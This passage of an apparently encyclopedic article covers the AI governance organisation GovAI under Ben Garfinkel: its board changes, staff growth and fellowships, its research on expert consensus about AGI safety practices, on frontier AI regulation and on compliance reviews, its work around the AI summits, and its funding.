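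A formal board of directors replaced the advisory board, and Dafoe and Cotra left. GovAI thanked them but gave no reason. Their departure meant that no employee of DeepMind or of GovAI's main funder sat on the board when it gained formal authority. This dealt with much of the objection from 2021, whether or not GovAI intended it to.

McCauley, Ord and Toner stayed on the board. After considering dozens of candidates, the board added Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge. GovAI had already listed Ding as an affiliate in 2021 and published two papers that he wrote with Dafoe that year.

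The British entity's board consisted of Ord and two GovAI employees, Anderljung and Paul Harding. Employees therefore held a majority, but the US entity had ultimate control.

By November 2026, GovAI no longer listed Ord on its main board, leaving Ding, McCauley, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toner. It listed Dafoe only as an affiliate and gave his job as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind. The Oxford Martin School's biography of Dafoe still describes him as a GovAI board member, but GovAI's own later records are better evidence.

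### From Acting Director to Executive Director

Garfinkel's title changed twice after he took over.

| Date | Garfinkel's title at GovAI | Dafoe's role at GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | None announced | Director, expected to continue as co-leader |
| October 2021 | Acting Director | President and advisory board member |
| May 2023 | Acting Director | President and advisory board member |
| May 2024 | Director | President and advisory board member |
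| Early 2025 | Director | No longer on the board |
| Early 2026 | Executive Director | No longer on the board |
| November 2026 | Executive Director | Affiliate |

GovAI dropped "Acting" from Garfinkel's title between May 2023 and May 2024, and adopted "Executive Director" between early 2025 and early 2026. No source gives an exact date or a reason for either change. His CNAS profile uses both "Director" and "Acting Director", while GovAI's website says he became Director in 2021 and omits the acting period.

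GovAI was already using the title "Director" in May 2024, before it had completed its separation from Effective Ventures, so the new board cannot explain the change to that title. The later change to "Executive Director" does not seem to have altered Garfinkel's job, since GovAI described his duties in almost the same words before and after it, as setting the organisation's direction and making key decisions.

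In May 2024, GovAI's description of Garfinkel's job as Director included overseeing its research. By early 2025, he was still called Director, but the description no longer included that duty, and Anderljung had become Director of Policy and Research.

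## GovAI under Garfinkel's direction

As director, Garfinkel has set GovAI's priorities, while others have done most of its research. The organisation mainly researches AI policy and trains people for jobs in AI governance. It publishes some of its research and prepares other analysis for particular governments and companies.

In 2025 a GovAI researcher compared the cost of building a large data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates, and found little difference. Another, Luca Righetti, has estimated how far AI could raise the risk of bioterrorism. If AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, he estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. According to GovAI, the specialists and forecasters who reviewed the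 work reached similar central estimates, but all of them were very uncertain.

GovAI's main training programme is the three-month Seasonal Fellowship. Fellows do a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people who work in the field. Research Scholars stay for a year, and GovAI lends some of them to institutions such as the British government's technology department. GovAI also runs a part-time online course on AI policy, which 16 people completed in 2025.

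### Growth and new offices

GovAI's annual reports show rapid growth, especially in the fellowships.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Expenses | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Seasonal fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Fellowship applications | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |

The 2025 report gives the number of fellows as 74 in Garfinkel's opening note and 81 in the body. GovAI does not explain the difference, but 81 matches the 125% increase it reports for the year.

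Spending almost doubled in 2025, although the staff grew by only a third. Facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out new offices, rose from about 10% of expenses to about 20% and accounted for roughly $1.8 million of the $5.8 million increase.

GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London in April 2025. It wanted to be closer to policymakers and to have more people to recruit from, according to its report for 2024. In October 2025 it held its first fellowship in Washington, DC. By late November 2026, GovAI had offices in London and Washington and some staff in San Francisco, and more than 100 people a year were taking part in the full-time fellowship.

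### From a research community to advice for decision-makers

Garfinkel's notes in the annual reports show how GovAI's stated purpose changed as it grew. In the note for 2021, he wrote that it was "still building a global research community" to help humanity navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI. He was considering an annual conference and research prizes, but also wanted to bring research closer to policy.

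Two years later he described the mission as shaping AI's lasting effects by helping important institutions make better decisions. In the 2025 note, the aim was to help "decision-makers" navigate the transition. Garfinkel kept the phrase about the transition but replaced humanity with decision-makers and dropped the research community from the mission.

In the 2023 note, Garfinkel wrote that GovAI had been pursuing its mission since 2016, but what he wrote in 2021 shows that its history was less straightforward. Still, he had hoped in 2019 that the group would eventually make concrete policy recommendations. Its audience probably changed the most. In 2023 Britain held the first global AI safety summit, the United States issued a long executive order on AI, and the European Union was finishing its AI Act. As Garfinkel saw it, governments and companies now felt pressure to act but did not know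 what to do.

By the start of 2026, Garfinkel considered it settled that AI would transform the world. He wrote that the main question was what decision-makers could do to "positively shape this transformation as it unfolds". He asked how they could get valuable AI systems developed quickly and adopted widely, and how they could protect the public from harms ranging from economic dislocation to national security threats. He thought decision-makers often lacked basic facts, such as how much AI was raising productivity or whether it was making terrorism easier. Government bodies were also short of expert staff. GovAI tries to provide those facts through its research and more experts through its fellowships.

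Garfinkel gave the benefits and the harms similar weight in this note, but left open the hard question of which should give way when speed and safety conflict. In his 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, he had argued that less hurried releases could make a lasting difference to the danger from unsafe AI. The two positions are compatible if companies can develop systems quickly and still release them carefully, but he did not make that argument in the note.

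His emphasis has also shifted. The 2023 note was mostly about risks, including the possibility of society losing control of AI. In the 2024 note, Garfinkel gave about as much attention to people who feared that technical barriers or regulation would prevent AI's benefits as he gave to risks. He did not mention loss of control in the 2025 note. The notes are weak evidence that his own views have changed, because they are addressed partly to donors and officials, and GovAI was trying to reach more American policymakers at the time.

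### What AI experts agreed on in 2023

As director, Garfinkel has been a named author on only a small part of GovAI's output. He is the last of seven authors on the survey described below, the last of five on a 2024 chapter about regulation, and the thirteenth of fourteen on a 2025 paper about outside reviews. These positions suggest that he advised or supervised more than he drafted, although author order is only a rough guide.

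For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do to reduce its risks. They invited 92 people in April and May 2023, and 51 replied (55.4%). Respondents rated 50 statements, 20 of them optional, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

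On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed. Five of the practices with the highest support each won the agreement of 98%, or all but one of the people who answered:

- assessing risks before releasing a model
- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- having outsiders audit models
- restricting how people can use models
- "red teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses

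Telling rival companies before releasing a powerful model had the least support, with a score of 0.4. Avoiding the release of models much more capable than any existing one scored 0.6.

These numbers probably overstate how much the experts would agree on actual rules. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. It is easier to agree that a company should test for dangerous capabilities than to agree on what it must do when it finds one.

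The sample was also limited, as the researchers chose the experts themselves and thought they had probably favoured people they knew of. About half of the respondents (25) worked at AI companies, while 13 worked in academia and 13 in civil society. Company employees gave the practices the highest average score, 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia.

Company employees were less enthusiastic about some practices that would constrain a company. Support for notifying a government before releasing a powerful model averaged 0.5 among employees and 1.5 among academics. But employees supported scrutiny between rival companies more than the other groups did. None of these differences on single practices was statistically significant, so they are at most hints about where the groups would disagree.

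### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and his co-authors had set out a simple account in which companies experiment, good practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators then write them into law. The 2024 chapter that Garfinkel wrote with Schuett and others deals with the last step, particularly how specific the legal requirements should be.

Regulators can govern frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, through broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or specific rules, such as a required test procedure. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and can encourage box-ticking. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommended that governments begin mainly with principles, have regulators and outside bodies closely watch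 how companies apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They thought regulation should probably become more specific over time.

The recommendation depends on several assumptions that Schuett and colleagues listed: that the risks were poorly understood and changing fast, that companies were best placed to invent new safety practices, that companies' incentives did not match the public interest, and that regulators had limited expertise and information. They wrote that a reader who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

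The most doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Judging also takes expertise and access, and the chapter assumes that regulators have little of either. If governments adopt the principles but never hire experts, companies will in effect decide for themselves what counts as safe. The proposal's call to build expertise is therefore essential.

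### Checking whether companies keep their promises

By May 2025, 12 AI companies had published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when they appear. Outsiders, and even many employees, could not easily tell whether the companies followed them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that companies hire an independent reviewer to check. Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to such reviews.

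A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The 98% figure for audits in the 2023 survey was for audits of models. Audits of how companies govern themselves, which are closer to compliance reviews, had less support, scoring 1.3 compared with 1.8 for model audits.

Homewood and colleagues argued that employees tend to follow policies better when they expect a review, and may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers. They also warned that reviewers may leak secrets or misuse what they learn. In one case they described, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. Reviews also take time and money, and a mistaken result could create a false sense of security. Among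 other remedies, they proposed recording which files reviewers open and limiting what each reviewer can see.

The paper offers companies three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a large accounting firm looks at documents such as organisation charts and public policies, and the company announces only that a review took place. At the highest, accountants and technical experts also examine internal reports, staff interviews and the company's models. The company publishes a summary every year and delays some of its plans if it is not complying in key areas.

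The lowest level would do little to solve the paper's starting problem, since the public would not learn whether the company had kept its promises. It might still be a useful first step for a company that would otherwise refuse any review. One co-author worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and that the paper names as a possible reviewer, so the authors had some interest in the outcome.

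The paper covered voluntary reviews, though Homewood and colleagues thought their analysis might also be relevant to reviews required by law. For 2026, GovAI planned research on auditing AI developers as part of its work on how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the European Union.

### The AI summits and China

Garfinkel played a larger role in GovAI's writing on international summits. He was the first author of *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, which came out before Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He wrote it with Lennart Heim, a GovAI researcher who studied how governments could use computing power to control AI. They thought the summit could have several useful results. GovAI highlighted one of these in its summary, writing that the summit might be a "critical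 and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance.

This was consistent with Garfinkel's older view that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technologies, as the Cold War powers did. The reason to act quickly was that governments were only beginning to build international arrangements for AI, and a country left out at the start might be harder to include later. China attended, though inviting it to one meeting was a modest form of cooperation.

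Garfinkel was also the first author of a piece on the second summit, which he and his colleagues saw as a chance to commit countries to an ambitious series of summits. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, he and four others again wrote that success depended on senior American and Chinese participation. He also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a large scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

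### Evidence of influence

GovAI has better evidence for some of its claims of influence than for others, and the effect of its fellowships is hard to measure. According to GovAI, former fellows in a 2024 survey estimated on average that the programme had advanced their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. But people cannot easily know how their careers would have gone otherwise, and former fellows have reason to think well of a programme that chose them.

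The 2025 report has a firmer figure, with about 60% of alumni in a longer-term AI governance job a year after their fellowship. But GovAI rejects more than 99% of applicants, so the people it accepts might well have found such jobs anyway. The annual reports do not compare alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place, which would be more informative.

Outsiders can check some of GovAI's claims about its research. For example, GovAI reported that expert testimony to both houses of the US Congress cited *Frontier AI Regulation*, and linked to the documents. The citations show that people close to policymaking used the paper, but not that it changed a decision. Garfinkel did not co-write the paper, so the citations are evidence about the organisation he runs rather than his own research.

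Official roles are somewhat stronger evidence of influence. Markus Anderljung, who led GovAI's policy research, was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In November 2024, GovAI and the British government's AI Security Institute jointly held a conference on safety frameworks. These roles suggest that governments value the group's expertise, although they don't show whose advice prevailed.

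GovAI's private advice is the hardest part of its work to assess. GovAI says it has given AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, but its annual reports do not name them or describe any changes the companies made, so readers cannot tell whether the advice made the frameworks stricter.

### Ties to companies and funders

Advising companies in private also makes GovAI's independence more important. The public objection in 2021 was to Dafoe's job at DeepMind, but GovAI's ties to the industry now go well beyond him. Two senior staff members, Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke, left for Anthropic. In November 2026, GovAI listed four affiliates who worked at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe. Former fellows have also taken jobs at the leading AI companies.

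Such moves are partly a sign that the training works, since GovAI wants its alumni to hold influential jobs. They may also make researchers reluctant to criticise a future employer. There is some evidence against this worry. In 2025 GovAI researchers published an analysis in which they raised concerns about company policies that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model.

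The funders GovAI named for 2025 were philanthropic organisations and individual donors, not companies. It has relied heavily on one of them, Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In spring 2024, GovAI expected a new grant from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for two years.

GovAI has acknowledged this reliance and said that a wider range of donors would make it more resilient. It planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024 and still planned to a year later. Its 2025 report lists several other funders but not how much each gave, so readers cannot tell whether GovAI now depends less on its largest funder.
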